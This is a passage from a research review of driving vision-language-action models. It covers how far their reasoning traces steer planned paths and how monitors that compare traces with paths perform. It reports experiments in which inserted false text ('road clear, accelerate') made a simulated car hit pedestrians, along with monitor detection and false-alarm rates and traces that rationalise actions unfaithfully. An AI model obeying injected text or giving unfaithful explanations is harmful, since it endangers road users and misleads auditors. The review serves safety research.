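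They were also small. A loss of 0.39 metres over two seconds corresponds to extra braking of 0.2 metres per second squared, although the inserted sentence was an order to stop. The effect grew in closed-loop driving, with the sentence inserted at every step. The car had covered 2.1 metres less than in an ordinary run after two seconds and 20.1 metres less after 5.9 seconds, the latter equivalent to braking at about 1.2 metres per second squared. This is probably because each new path starts from a slower car whose recent motion already includes the braking, so the small reductions in speed add up.

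Alpamayo-R1's paths also moved in the right direction, but by only 0.04 to 0.07 metres. Nguyen and colleagues describe these effects as three to five times weaker than Alpamayo 1.5's, though the ratios of their averages range from 1.6 for acceleration to 8 for the pedestrian. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, but Alpamayo 1.5's newer backbone and larger training set may also have contributed.

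In the most worrying test, there was an obstacle in the simulated road, and the inserted text contained a false statement that the road was clear and an instruction to accelerate. Without this text, Alpamayo 1.5 always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in 4 of 4 trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in 3 of 4. The text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane.

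The difference between four and three crashes could easily be chance, but the difference between the pedestrian near the kerb and the stopped car probably isn't. Nguyen and colleagues attribute it to visual salience: the text can override the images when an obstacle is hard to see, but not when it dominates the view. The model's ordinary traces fit this explanation. They mentioned a pedestrian in the lane in 76% to 86% of cases, depending on distance, and a stopped car blocking the lane in at least 99%. But a pedestrian and a car differ in more than visibility, so a proper test would vary the size, distance and contrast of one kind of obstacle.

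CARLA's images also look different from the real recordings Alpamayo was trained on. This probably weakened the model's visual signal and gave the text more influence, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the effect sizes as upper bounds. They expect the effects to have the same direction on real images.

### Five contradictory rationales in one scene

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5. They used a scene from nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light, and inserted five incompatible rationales: slow down for a pedestrian, brake for a red light, accelerate, turn left and turn right. If the path followed the text, the five paths would diverge.

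They repeated the test with the images masked, the past motion masked, and both masked, then judged the plotted paths by eye.

| Information left besides the text | Alpamayo 1.5 | OpenREAD |
|---|---|---|
| Images and past motion | No effect | No effect |
| Images only | No effect | No effect |
| Past motion only | No effect | Some effect |
| Neither | No effect | Clear effect |

The rationales had no effect on OpenREAD, another driving VLA, as long as it had images, but it followed them more as it lost other information. Alpamayo 1.5's five paths stayed close together even when the text was the only remaining description of the scene. Its path also barely changed when the researchers removed the rationale and kept the other inputs. They conclude that its path generator never uses the rationale, which is a strong claim to base on one scene.

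The rest of *CausalDriveBench* covers far more scenes, with 7,285 questions that test whether a model can distinguish objects affecting the car now from those that might soon affect it and those that are merely visible. At a junction, a green light could be affecting the car now, a pedestrian waiting at the crossing might soon affect it, and a parked car could be merely visible. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing, while the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2 reached 70.6%. The scoring counted answers in the wrong format as errors, so part of the gap may come from poor instruction-following rather than poor causal understanding. OpenREAD scored only 2.3 points lower than the general-purpose model it was built on.

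Chembu and colleagues suspect that Alpamayo's consistency reward narrowed its reasoning to explanations of typical driving. They base this on three models trained in different ways and did not retrain any of them with another reward, so it remains a hypothesis.

Across the 13 models tested, accuracy on the questions about causes had almost no correlation with path error (about −0.1). An auditor therefore can't use good answers as evidence of good planning, or the reverse.

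The benchmark also gives models a text description of a change, such as a pedestrian stepping onto the crossing, and has them plan a new path from the same images. ORION's path remained essentially unchanged in 98.7% of 1,000 cases and Alpamayo 1.5's in 34%. Alpamayo 1.5's path changed meaningfully in the right direction in only 16.8%. These tests use a described scenario rather than the model's own trace, and it may be sensible for a planner to rely on its cameras over a text description. Still, the results suggest that text can move Alpamayo 1.5's path more often than the single-scene experiment implies.

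### Why the studies disagree about Alpamayo 1.5

| | Manalu and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Chembu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 349 real driving events from NVIDIA | Simulated roads in CARLA | One real scene from nuScenes |
| Inserted text | Edited versions of the model's trace | A fixed order to stop or accelerate | Five contradictory rationales |
| Check on the procedure | Re-inserted trace, paraphrase | Re-inserted trace | None described |
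| Measure | Distance, relative to blank cameras | Forward distance, also in closed loop | Plots judged by eye |
| Verdict on the text's influence | Weak | Strong | None |

The first two verdicts differ less than their wording suggests. The effect of the content edits by Manalu and colleagues was equivalent to constant braking at 0.07 to 0.09 metres per second squared. The effect of the orders to stop by Nguyen and colleagues was equivalent to about 0.2, only two to three times as large. This conversion is rough because the figures from Manalu and colleagues also include steering.

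Much of the disagreement comes from how each group judges whether an effect is large. Losing all camera images is a drastic change, so the effect of almost any edit to a sentence looks small beside it. Nguyen and colleagues instead use Cohen's *d*, which divides the average change by its spread. The orders to stop had a *d* of about −1, which statisticians conventionally call large, but a tiny change can also produce a large *d* if it is consistent enough. Their other measure, the distance lost in closed-loop driving, includes effects that build up over many steps, which a test on recorded scenes cannot capture.

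The remaining gap has several plausible causes. The text may have had more influence in CARLA because the images were unfamiliar to the model. The CARLA roads were also empty, so no visible obstacle or traffic called for a different speed, whereas many edits to the NVIDIA recordings contradicted what the cameras clearly showed. An instruction to stop also requires a bigger change than switching a nudge from left to right.

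Work on the robot model DeepThinkVLA suggests that the effect of editing its reasoning depends heavily on its other inputs. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) gave the model a corrupted instruction but inserted the reasoning it would have written for the correct one, which recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate. The inserted reasoning supplied information that the model could not get from its instruction. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, edits to the same model's reasoning did not significantly change its success.

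On this reasoning, text should influence a model most when it has neither images nor past motion, so the results of Chembu and colleagues are hardest to accept in that condition. Their result with images does not conflict with the other two studies, because a shift of 0.4 metres would barely be visible on a plot of a path tens of metres long. But Nguyen and colleagues found that text moved the path even when the images were clear, so it is odd that five contradictory rationales had no visible effect when the images were removed.

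One possible explanation is that the inserted text never reached the action expert. Re-inserting the model's own trace would not reveal this fault, because the path would stay the same whether or not the text arrived. Testing for it requires inserting a sentence known to change the path. Another explanation is that the inputs were so unlike the training data that the action expert fell back on one default path.

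The setup may also have changed which part of the model produced the path. The benchmark's main path tests prompted Alpamayo 1.5 to write waypoints as text, but its action expert normally produces the path. Chembu and colleagues do not say whether the masking experiment used the same prompt. The benchmark also supplied a rear camera and frames spread over 1.5 seconds, while the Alpamayo-R1 release is set up for two forward cameras and frames spread over 0.4 seconds.

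A decisive experiment would run Alpamayo 1.5 on NVIDIA's own recordings, in its normal input format, with the insertion method and sentences that worked in CARLA. It would use the same starting noise for each pair of paths and report changes along and across the lane in metres. It would then mask the images and past motion in stages. If the sentences moved the path much less than in CARLA, unfamiliar images or empty roads would explain most of the gap between the first two studies. Repeating the test on NVIDIA recordings of empty roads would distinguish between these explanations. If the paths spread apart once the images were masked, the result of Chembu and colleagues would probably be due to a fault in the insertion method or input format. A closed-loop version with realistic images would show whether small effects also build up outside CARLA.

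### Agreement can hide a lack of influence

In two of the studies, the model whose text best matched its driving was among the least influenced by the text's meaning. In CARLA, ORION's speed matched its text in 74% to 100% of cases, while agreement for Alpamayo 1.5 fell as low as 13%, but only Alpamayo 1.5 followed the inserted text. On the recorded drives, AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side about 90% of the time, and Alpamayo 1.5's about half the time. But changing the text's meaning had a larger effect on Alpamayo 1.5 (14% to 19% of the camera effect) than on AutoVLA (1% to 10%).

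This pattern appears in only three model families, and flaws in both agreement measures make Alpamayo look less consistent than it probably is. The pattern therefore doesn't establish a general trade-off between agreement and influence. But it does confirm, with real planners, that high agreement can come from a common cause, such as the images in ORION's case. An auditor who ranked these models by agreement alone would put the least faithful traces first.

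### Real influence lets errors through

Nguyen and colleagues see a dilemma in their results. If the text influences the path, as in Alpamayo 1.5, an investigator can learn something from it about why the car acted, but a false sentence can also make the car act wrongly. If the text has no meaningful influence, as in ORION, its errors are mostly harmless to the driving, but it does not explain the driving either.

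A model can make such errors without any tampering. On CARLA's empty suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 tended to get stuck while its traces mentioned nonexistent speed bumps and animals, and it did not finish the route in any of four trials. When the researchers inserted the instruction to accelerate, it finished every time. The false traces were therefore at least part of what held the car back, and an investigator who read them would have learned part of why the planner got stuck.

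The crash tests suggest that the dilemma is most serious when an obstacle is hard to see. The text has more influence then, but the model writes it from the same poor view, so it is probably also more likely to be wrong. None of these studies measured how often the text is both influential and wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest detecting false statements before they reach the path generator, or limiting how much the text can affect safety-critical actions. For example, a designer could let the trace add braking but never cancel braking prompted by the images. This would have prevented the crashes with pedestrians but not the braking for phantom speed bumps. It would also make the trace less informative, because a car could brake while its trace described the road as clear.

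Lin and colleagues propose the more radical solution of generating the action before the explanation. In their driving and robot tests, models trained in this order outperformed models that reasoned first. Because the explanation comes after the action it describes, a mistake in it can't affect that action, but an auditor can no longer test the explanation's influence by editing it.

Even when the text comes before the path, editing it is suited to auditing a model rather than monitoring it during driving. Manalu and colleagues' design needs nine paths per scene: the original, one from the re-inserted trace, one from the paraphrase, five from the edited traces and one with blank cameras. Using three random seeds raises the total to 27. The optimised Alpamayo 1 takes 155 milliseconds per run, so generating the paths one after another would take about 4.2 seconds. A car moving at 10 metres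 per second would travel about 42 metres in that time.

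## Tests of a runtime monitor that compares trace with trajectory

A monitor in the car can compare each trace with its accompanying path without rerunning the planner. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) built such monitors and tested them on Alpamayo 1.5. They ran the model in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that uses 3D scenes reconstructed from real drives, and collected 150 trace-path pairs. Annotators judged whether each trace was reliable, whether the path performed the stated manoeuvre, and whether the path was safe. The resulting benchmark is called DriveAlignBench.

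### A third of the traces were unreliable

The annotators counted a trace as reliable if it was grounded in the camera images, proposed a safe manoeuvre and gave a reason that supported the manoeuvre. They judged the traces without looking at the path. Of the 150 traces, 100 passed. Among the 50 that failed, 43 made a false or unsupported claim about the scene, 7 proposed something unsafe and 6 were incoherent (6 traces failed on two counts).

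In one failure, the model wrote that it was keeping its distance from a vehicle directly ahead in its lane, but the vehicle was in the next lane. In another, it proposed nudging left to overtake while a car was coming the other way.

| Stated decision | Reliable traces |
|---|---|
| Keep to the lane | 61 of 75 (81%) |
| Track a set speed | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Follow a lead vehicle | 40 of 52 (77%) |
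| Search for a gap | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| Change lane | 16 of 42 (38%) |
| Yield | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Accelerate to pass | 3 of 10 (30%) |

The model described routine, visible situations fairly well but did much worse when it had to work out how the lanes connect, where its route goes or whether a gap is open. Those are also situations where a warning would be most useful.

The 43 traces with false or unsupported claims are 29% of the total, while Mayumu and colleagues found an invented object in 9% of their runs with Alpamayo-R1. Much of the difference probably comes from how errors were defined. The program Mayumu and colleagues used checked whether a type of object was present, but the DriveAlignBench annotators also rejected traces that put a real vehicle in the wrong lane or called it slow when the images did not show its relative speed.

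A false trace makes the comparison with the path unreliable. Suppose the trace is "Stop for the red light" but the light is green. If the path also has the car stop, the monitor raises no alarm, and the car brakes for no reason in moving traffic. If the path has the car continue, the monitor raises an alarm even though continuing is sensible.

For this reason, Yu and colleagues tested their monitors only on the 100 pairs with reliable traces. A car on the road has no annotators to make that selection. The excluded pairs contained 8 of the benchmark's 17 unsafe paths, so the main test omits nearly half of the cases that a safety monitor should catch.

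An automatic screen for false traces would have to compare them with the scene. Foutter and colleagues use Google's Gemini model to check the planner's scene description against the forward camera image, but they do this to label training data, not to monitor a moving car.

### From matching labels to lane positions

The simplest of the three monitors matches labels. It uses a dictionary of 200 phrases to convert the trace into meta-actions, and thresholds on speed, acceleration and curvature to convert the path into the same set of meta-actions. The trace and path pass only if every manoeuvre stated in the trace appears in the path, in the same order.

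The second, the ego-frame monitor, replaces the dictionary with an AI judge that receives the trace and a table describing the path. The table gives the car's position, speed, sideways velocity and acceleration at waypoints 0.8 seconds apart. The judge scores the match from 1 (contradiction) to 5 (clear agreement), and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. A language model can interpret "move over" or "position for the upcoming turn" without a dictionary entry. But the positions are relative to the direction the car was pointing at the start, so bends in the road can cause errors, as they can with the endpoint rule of Manalu and colleagues.

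The lane-aware monitor adds a detailed map. It lists the routes that the lanes allow from the car's current position and picks the one closest to the planned path:

$$\text{route}=\arg\min_j\sum_{k=0}^{64} e_{k,j}^2$$

Here $e_{k,j}$ is the sideways distance of waypoint $k$ from the centre of route $j$. The judge then receives the original numbers plus the car's distance from the lane centre, the change in that distance since the start, and the changes in heading of both the path and the route.

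With the same judge, the ego-frame monitor flagged one pair that the lane-aware monitor passed. The trace was "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane", but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the line the car had been pointing along. The lane itself curved about 8 metres to the right. Relative to the lane's centre, the car moved from 0.96 metres on the right to 0.54 metres on the left, a leftward nudge of 1.5 metres.

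The monitor picks the route that best matches the path, which may not be the route the car should take. A car that takes the wrong turning can stay centred in its lane, so the judge has to detect the error from the change of heading.

### Detecting contradictions

Among the 100 reliable pairs, the annotators found 26 in which the path contradicted, omitted or materially departed from the stated manoeuvre. Yu and colleagues scored how well the monitors found these contradictions with $F_1$, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

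$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The tests used four judges: a small open model (Qwen3.5-4B), a large open model (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and Jev 1.14, which returns a probability for each possible score instead of writing text.

| Monitor | Judge | Contradictions caught (of 26) | Consistent pairs flagged (of 74) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label matching | None | 9 | 13 | 0.38 |
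| Ego-frame | Qwen | 22 | 28 | 0.58 |
| | DeepSeek | 19 | 16 | 0.62 |
| | Opus | 18 | 15 | 0.61 |
| | Jev | 21 | 28 | 0.56 |
| Lane-aware | Qwen | 23 | 16 | 0.71 |
| | DeepSeek | 21 | 7 | 0.78 |
| | Opus | 21 | 4 | 0.82 |
| | Jev | 23 | 22 | 0.65 |

Label matching does worse than an alarm that fires on every pair, which would have a precision of 26% and an $F_1$ of 0.41.

Adding lane positions helped every judge, mainly by removing false alarms. The small Qwen model with lane positions beat Opus without them. Across the four judges, the lane-aware monitor corrected false alarms on 21 different pairs. In 16 of these, the car's sideways movement relative to the lane differed by at least a metre from its sideways movement relative to its initial heading. Yu and colleagues also rewrote the judge's examples and scoring guide for the new evidence, so the gain reflects both changes.

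Some of the remaining errors come from reading a trace too literally, as when Qwen rejected a "stop" because the nearly stationary car was creeping at a few centimetres per second. Others come from missing evidence. "Keep distance to the lead vehicle" describes the gap between two cars, but the judge receives only one car's motion. When the speed along one path rose gently from 9.3 to 10.2 metres per second, Qwen treated the gap as closing, although the annotators considered the path consistent and safe.

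The monitor caught 21 of 26 contradictions, but a sample this small is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 62% to 91%. One annotator labelled most of the pairs. A second checked ten of them and agreed on consistency and safety every time.

### Contradictions and danger

A contradiction between trace and path can serve as a safety warning only if it tends to accompany dangerous paths, as it did in DriveAlignBench. Among the paths with reliable traces, 7 of the 9 unsafe ones contradicted the trace, compared with 19 of the 91 safe ones. Of the contradictory paths, 27% were unsafe, compared with 3% of the consistent ones. If contradiction and danger were unrelated, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in a thousand samples.

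Nine unsafe paths are still very few, so Yu and colleagues searched 117 hazardous or unusual scenes for more. They found 15 unsafe paths with reliable traces, and 10 of them contradicted the trace. The annotators found this challenge set harder to label. Before discussing their differences, they agreed on consistency for 14 of 18 pairs and on reliability for 13 of 19.

Difficult scenes could explain the association, as with the fidelity scores of Mayumu and colleagues. The annotators could also see the trace when they judged safety. They were supposed to ignore it, but an obvious contradiction between the trace and the path could have made the path look less safe.

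In the main test, 2 of the 9 unsafe paths agreed with their traces, as did 5 of the 15 in the challenge set. No consistency monitor can be expected to catch such paths.

### Monitors that ignore the text

Yu and colleagues compared their monitors with two that do not use the trace. SelfOracle is a network that learns to reproduce ordinary camera images and raises an alarm when it reproduces a new image badly, which suggests an unfamiliar situation. Time Headway raises an alarm when another road user is inside the area the car could reach within two seconds.

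| Monitor | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | Safe paths flagged (of 91) | Challenge set flagged (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle, standard | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| SelfOracle, variational | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Time Headway | 4 | 33 | 4 |
| Label matching | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| Ego-frame, Opus | 5 | 28 | 7 |
| Lane-aware, Opus | 7 | 18 | 7 |
| Lane-aware, Jev | 7 | 38 | 10 |

In the main test, the lane-aware monitor with Opus found more unsafe paths than any other monitor tested, without an unusual number of false alarms. Lane positions gave no clear advantage on the challenge set.

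This comparison does not show that the trace was responsible, because the consistency monitors also receive the planned path and, in the lane-aware version, a map. Neither SelfOracle nor Time Headway uses the path. For example, the lane-aware monitor flagged an unsafe path that turned left into the kerb, and a program with a map of the kerb could detect that without any text. Yu and colleagues describe their two baselines as simple reference points. A stronger monitor, *Argus* (2025), monitors an end-to-end planner for hazards and steps in when it detects one. They could not run it because AlpaSim does not provide the traffic-light states and physical boundaries it needs.

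Research on internal states shows how to run a fairer test, by comparing the monitor with one that doesn't use those states. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) studied VAD, a planner that writes no trace. They trained a small network to predict from VAD's internal states when its planned path would be more than 2 metres off on average. This network reached an AUC of 0.868, while one that received only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path reached 0.924. Adding the internal states to those inputs brought no clear improvement. The planned path helps define the error in this test, so they repeated it for failures that depend on nearby road users and road edges, and again found no measurable benefit from the internal states.

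The same design would work for traces. A judge could receive the path and lane positions from DriveAlignBench and estimate whether each path was unsafe, once with the trace and once without it. If the trace made no difference, the monitor's success would come from the path and lane positions.

Monitors that use internal states are more common for robot arms than for driving. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), for instance, uses a model's activations to estimate how far a task has progressed. For auditors, *What Do They See?* (2026) compares Alpamayo 1's internal states layer by layer before and after removing an object from the front-camera image. The comparison shows where in the network the object registers, but it requires an edited image and a second run. No monitor newer than those of Yu and colleagues appears to have been tested on driving traces.

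### False alarms in ordinary driving

The best monitor flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths and 18 of the 91 safe ones, so 28% of its alarms were about a real danger. That share depends heavily on how common unsafe paths are. If $p$ is the share of plans that are unsafe, $r$ the share of unsafe plans flagged and $f$ the share of safe plans flagged, the chance that an alarm is right is

$$\frac{rp}{rp+f(1-p)}$$

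In the benchmark, $p$ was 9%. If it were one plan in 10,000 on the road, then with $r=7/9$ and $f=18/91$ the result would be about 0.0004, or one correct alarm in 2,500. At ten plans a second, the monitor would raise about two false alarms a second. Over 10,000 plans, or about 17 minutes of driving, it would raise nearly 2,000 false alarms for one unsafe plan, and it would have a two-in-nine chance of missing that plan.

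A better judge would not reduce the number of safe paths flagged. The best monitor flagged 18, of which 14 did contradict their traces, and a perfect consistency monitor would have flagged 19. The planner often departs from its stated manoeuvre without putting anyone at risk, and those cases cannot be distinguished from the dangerous ones by comparing the text with the path.

The false-alarm rate may be lower on ordinary roads than in the test, because Yu and colleagues chose their pairs for variety. They first covered 40 categories of scene, then favoured simulated drives with kinds of decision they had not yet collected. Lane changes appear in 42 of the 150 traces, far more often than in a normal drive, where a car mostly follows another vehicle in its lane. If the monitor flagged only 1% of safe plans in normal driving, it would still raise a false alarm every ten seconds, and about one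 alarm in 130 would be correct. However, the test excluded all unreliable traces, and these would add false alarms.

False alarms also add up quickly in monitors that don't use reasoning text. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) drew a planner's path onto the camera image and had a vision-language model judge whether it would lead to a collision. On its own, the Qwen model flagged only 4.6% of the paths that led to one. They then used labelled examples to set the alarm threshold so that the monitor would miss about a tenth of the colliding paths. On new CARLA scenarios, it caught 89.6% of those paths but also flagged 51.8% of the safe frames, which would mean about five false alarms a second at ten plans a second.

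### Keeping up with the planner

Yu and colleagues measured the monitors against a planning cycle of 100 milliseconds.

| Monitor | Median time per check | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Label matching | 0.002 s | 0.003 s |
| Lane-aware, Jev | 0.10 s | 0.16 s |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek | 3.75 s | 12.3 s |
| Lane-aware, Qwen | 30.5 s | 45.6 s |

Opus, the most accurate judge, has no timing because its queries ran through a batch-processing service. DeepSeek could check about one plan in 38, and a car moving at 10 metres per second would travel 37 metres before the verdict arrived. Qwen takes almost five times the 6.4 seconds that the path covers, because it generates nearly 4,800 tokens per check, mostly hidden reasoning. Jev almost keeps up because it generates no text, but it wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 consistent pairs, while Opus flagged 4.

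These times exclude the time needed to prepare the map evidence. The DeepSeek and Jev figures include network delay but come from data-centre hardware. Guo and Su (2026) write in *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* that a single run of a vision-language model takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds on typical in-car hardware, while a control loop has to finish in 20 to 100 milliseconds.

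Checking every plan may be unnecessary, since each plan covers several seconds and overlaps with the next. Checking once a second would also cut the best monitor's false alarms from two a second to one every five seconds. But a dangerous plan could then go unchecked for most of a second.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait for a second alarm. Yu and colleagues tested this with the lane-aware monitor and Qwen on 92 pairs, using the traces and paths from the steps just before each pair.

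| Rule for raising an alarm | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current plan flagged | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Two plans in a row flagged | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Three plans in a row flagged | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Two of the last three flagged | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

Requiring two alarms in a row cut false alarms from 16 to 2, but the monitor then caught only 15 of the 25 contradictions instead of 22. Some of the 7 it no longer caught may have lasted for only one plan, and the next plan might have corrected them before the car had moved more than about a metre. The test cannot show whether this happened, because the annotators labelled only the final plan in each sequence. It also measured whether alarms matched the consistency labels, not whether the plans were unsafe. If one plan in 10,000 were unsafe, only about one alarm in 320 would be correct, even if the rule made false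 safety alarms eight times rarer and lost no real ones.

### What an alarm should trigger

The monitor's threshold can be set according to how disruptive the response to an alarm is. If the lane-aware monitor raises an alarm only at the lowest score, 77% to 88% of its alarms are real contradictions, depending on the judge, but it catches only 27% to 42% of all contradictions. Yu and colleagues suggest this setting for a disruptive response, such as a fallback manoeuvre. If the monitor raises an alarm at any score below 5, it catches at least 92% of contradictions, but more than half of its alarms are false. This setting suits a less disruptive response, such as logging the plan for later review.

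Even the strict setting may not be good enough to trigger a fallback, because most contradictions in the benchmark were harmless and an unnecessary emergency stop on a motorway is itself dangerous. Yu and colleagues ran their monitors on recorded pairs, so the alarms did not affect the driving. Whether acting on such alarms would prevent accidents is untested.

In the CARLA simulator, *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) uses a monitor that compares a driving VLA's path with the navigation command, rather than with the model's own trace. When the path and the command conflict, the monitor hands control to a rule-based planner. The simulator gives this planner the true positions of all other road users, which makes the planner a much better fallback than a real car would have.

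*AutoAgent0* (2026) gives the clearest evidence of how much the response matters, though it does not use reasoning traces. A program checks each path against independently detected objects and the road layout, and rejects paths that fail. The table shows the results of adding parts of the system to the planner SparseDriveV2, again in CARLA.

| System | Collisions per route | Routes completed successfully |
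|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| With path checks and a cautious fallback | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| With better object detection as well | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| With a search for alternative manoeuvres as well | 0.145 | 83.4% |

The checks alone prevented most collisions, but the car completed slightly fewer routes because its only alternatives were to drive cautiously or stop. When the system could also look for a way round an obstacle, it completed many more routes but had somewhat more collisions. A trace monitor would have the same trade-off, with the added difficulty that a contradiction does not show whether the text or the path is wrong.

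### Choosing the path that fits the trace

A system could generate several actions and carry out one that matches the text, instead of raising an alarm. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with a simulated robot arm in *Do What You Say*. Their model writes a short plan, such as "pick up the soup". It then generates ten sequences of movements, and a simulator predicts how each would end. GPT-4o compares the predicted final images with the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

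| Test | Model alone | With selection |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| New combinations of learned skills | 38% | 53% |
| New background and camera angle | 25% | 45% |

These success rates are for the model with the most training data. With the smallest training set, selection did not help on new combinations of skills (16% with it, 18% without), probably because none of the ten sequences was good enough.

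Selection works here because the plans were usually right and the errors were usually in the movements. On familiar tasks, the model with the smallest training set wrote a correct plan every time. But in DriveAlignBench a third of the traces were unreliable, so forcing the path to match the trace would sometimes replace a safe path with a dangerous one. If the model wrote "nudge left to overtake" while a car was approaching, selection would favour the path towards that car.

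Timing is also easier for a robot arm than for a car, because an arm can pause until a check finishes. The monitor added an average of 347 milliseconds per step, but each GPT-4o check took 7 to 10 seconds in the background. Wu and colleagues also predicted outcomes with an exact copy of the simulated world. A driving system would need a model of how other road users will react.

Selection changes how useful the text is as evidence. If the system carries out only actions that match the plan, the plan affects what the robot does, regardless of its role inside the network. The same would hold for a car, although its trace could still give a false reason for the manoeuvre.

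*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) offers an alternative for Alpamayo planners that does not require judging the trace. An adjustable weight strengthens or weakens the trace's influence on the path, and a weight of 1 leaves the model unchanged. Adjusting the weight from step to step gave better closed-loop driving than keeping it fixed. An auditor would then need the log to include the weight as well as the text, because a trace is weaker evidence about the path when its influence has been reduced.

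## Training on human explanations and the pull towards plausible text

A driving model learns to write traces from examples. The people or AI models that wrote those examples had usually only watched the drive, so they explained actions they had not taken. Training on such text rewards the model for writing what an observer would find reasonable, regardless of what its own planner is doing.

### Reasons written by spectators

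In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) introduced BDD-X, an early dataset of this kind. They hired online workers who knew US driving rules to watch dashcam videos of about 40 seconds each and imagine that they were driving instructors. For each action, the workers typed what the car did in one box ("The car is moving into the left lane") and why in another ("because the school bus in front of it is stopping"). They could move back and forth through the video and see what happened next before explaining an action. The dataset covers 77 hours of driving and more than 26,000 actions.

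Kim and colleagues described their reference texts as post-hoc rationalisations. They acknowledged that the drivers never gave reasons and that nobody can write down how a neural network reached its decision.

Much of a typical reason can be guessed from the action alone. CIDEr measures word overlap between two texts, giving more weight to distinctive words. When two workers described an action identically, their reasons had a CIDEr score of 201. A reason from a different video with the same action still scored 137, or 68% as much. A model could therefore learn to write passable reasons for "the car stops" without detecting much about why a particular car stopped.

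Kim and colleagues distinguished introspective explanations, which draw on the controller's internal state, from rationalisations, which justify its output afterwards, and they built systems to produce both. Their controller was a network that predicted acceleration and steering from images, with an attention map showing which parts of the image it weighted most. They trained the controller, froze it, and then trained three text generators that all received its outputs. The first generator had its own attention map, the second reused the controller's, and the third had its own but was penalised when that map differed from the controller's.

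| Text generator | Overlap with human reasons (CIDEr-D) | Reasons judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Own attention (rationalisation) | 62.0 | 64.0% |
| Controller's attention | 66.1 | 62.4% |
| Own attention, trained to match the controller's | 69.5 | 66.0% |

The human judgements covered 250 video intervals, so the gaps between the generators amount to a few intervals and could easily be chance. The differences in overlap were also smaller when the controller used by the two introspective generators was not trained to concentrate its attention on fewer regions. Those generators then scored 62.2 and 64.2, close to the rationalisation generator's 62.0.

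Both measures assess plausibility, because one compares the text with what spectators wrote and the other has new spectators rate it. Neither tests whether the text reflects the controller's computation, and a closer tie to the controller may even lower the scores. Kim and colleagues suggest that the generator using the controller's own attention may have done worse with the judges because the controller also attends to places that could matter, such as a spot where there might be a stop sign, and this may interfere with text generation.

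Later datasets had explanations that focused on the objects behind a decision. According to the review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), BDD-OIA added such explanations to complicated scenes from BDD-X. The review also describes a human evaluation in which textual explanations increased trust.

### What imitation rewards

In supervised training, a model like Alpamayo learns to produce a reference trace $z$ and the human driver's path $a$ from the inputs $o$. The loss, which training reduces, has two parts:

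$$-\log\pi(z,a\mid o)=-\log\pi(z\mid o)-\log\pi(a\mid z,o)$$

Training on one recorded scene then works as follows:

1. An observer writes a reason for what the driver did.
2. The first part of the loss raises the probability of the observer's words. Any visual feature that predicts those words helps.
3. The second part raises the probability of the driver's path. Any feature that predicts the path helps, including features the words leave out.
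4. Neither part checks whether the features behind the words are also the features behind the path.

Suppose a dataset has 100 scenes in which a pedestrian is crossing and the driver slows down. In 95 of them, a car ahead also brakes for the pedestrian. The observer labels every scene "Slow down for the pedestrian on the crossing". One planner tracks the pedestrian and brakes in all 100 scenes. Another brakes when the car ahead does, so it brakes in only 95. Both recognise pedestrians well enough to write the label.

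If both planners give the label a probability of 0.9, each has a text loss of $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.1. If the copying planner instead reports its real reason, giving a probability of 0.9 to "Slow down because the car ahead is braking", a probability of at most 0.1 is left for the label, and its text loss rises to at least 2.3. Training therefore pushes it away from the true report and towards the observer's explanation. The difference between the planners shows only in the five scenes with no car ahead, where the copying planner writes that it is slowing down but drives on.

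A monitor that compares the trace with the path could catch the contradiction in those five scenes. It would find no contradiction in the other 95, where the trace is grounded and matches the path but gives the wrong reason.

Imitation can still give the text some influence over the path. The second part of the loss conditions the path on the reference trace, and whoever wrote that trace knew what the driver did next. Where the images leave two manoeuvres open, such as nudging past a van or waiting behind it, the trace shows which one the driver chose, so a planner that follows it gets a lower loss. This should make the stated decision more faithful than the stated reason, since a planner can learn to follow "nudge left" and ignore the explanation that comes after it.

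Alpamayo's training also limits how much path errors can be used to correct the text. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a backbone that learns both the trace and the path, with the path encoded as discrete tokens. The action expert, which generates the path the car follows, learns from the backbone's internal state, but NVIDIA blocks the action expert's errors from adjusting the backbone. If the action expert ignores the stated reason, this stage of training does not change the reason.

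### How NVIDIA built the Chain of Causation data

NVIDIA built its Chain of Causation dataset to correct three faults in earlier collections of driving explanations.

| Fault | Example | NVIDIA's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Vague behaviour | Advice to be cautious | Name at most one speed decision and one steering decision from a fixed list |
| Superficial reasons | Sunny weather, a wide road | Include only factors that directly influence the decision |
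| Causes from the future | An event later in the video | Use only causes visible before the decision |

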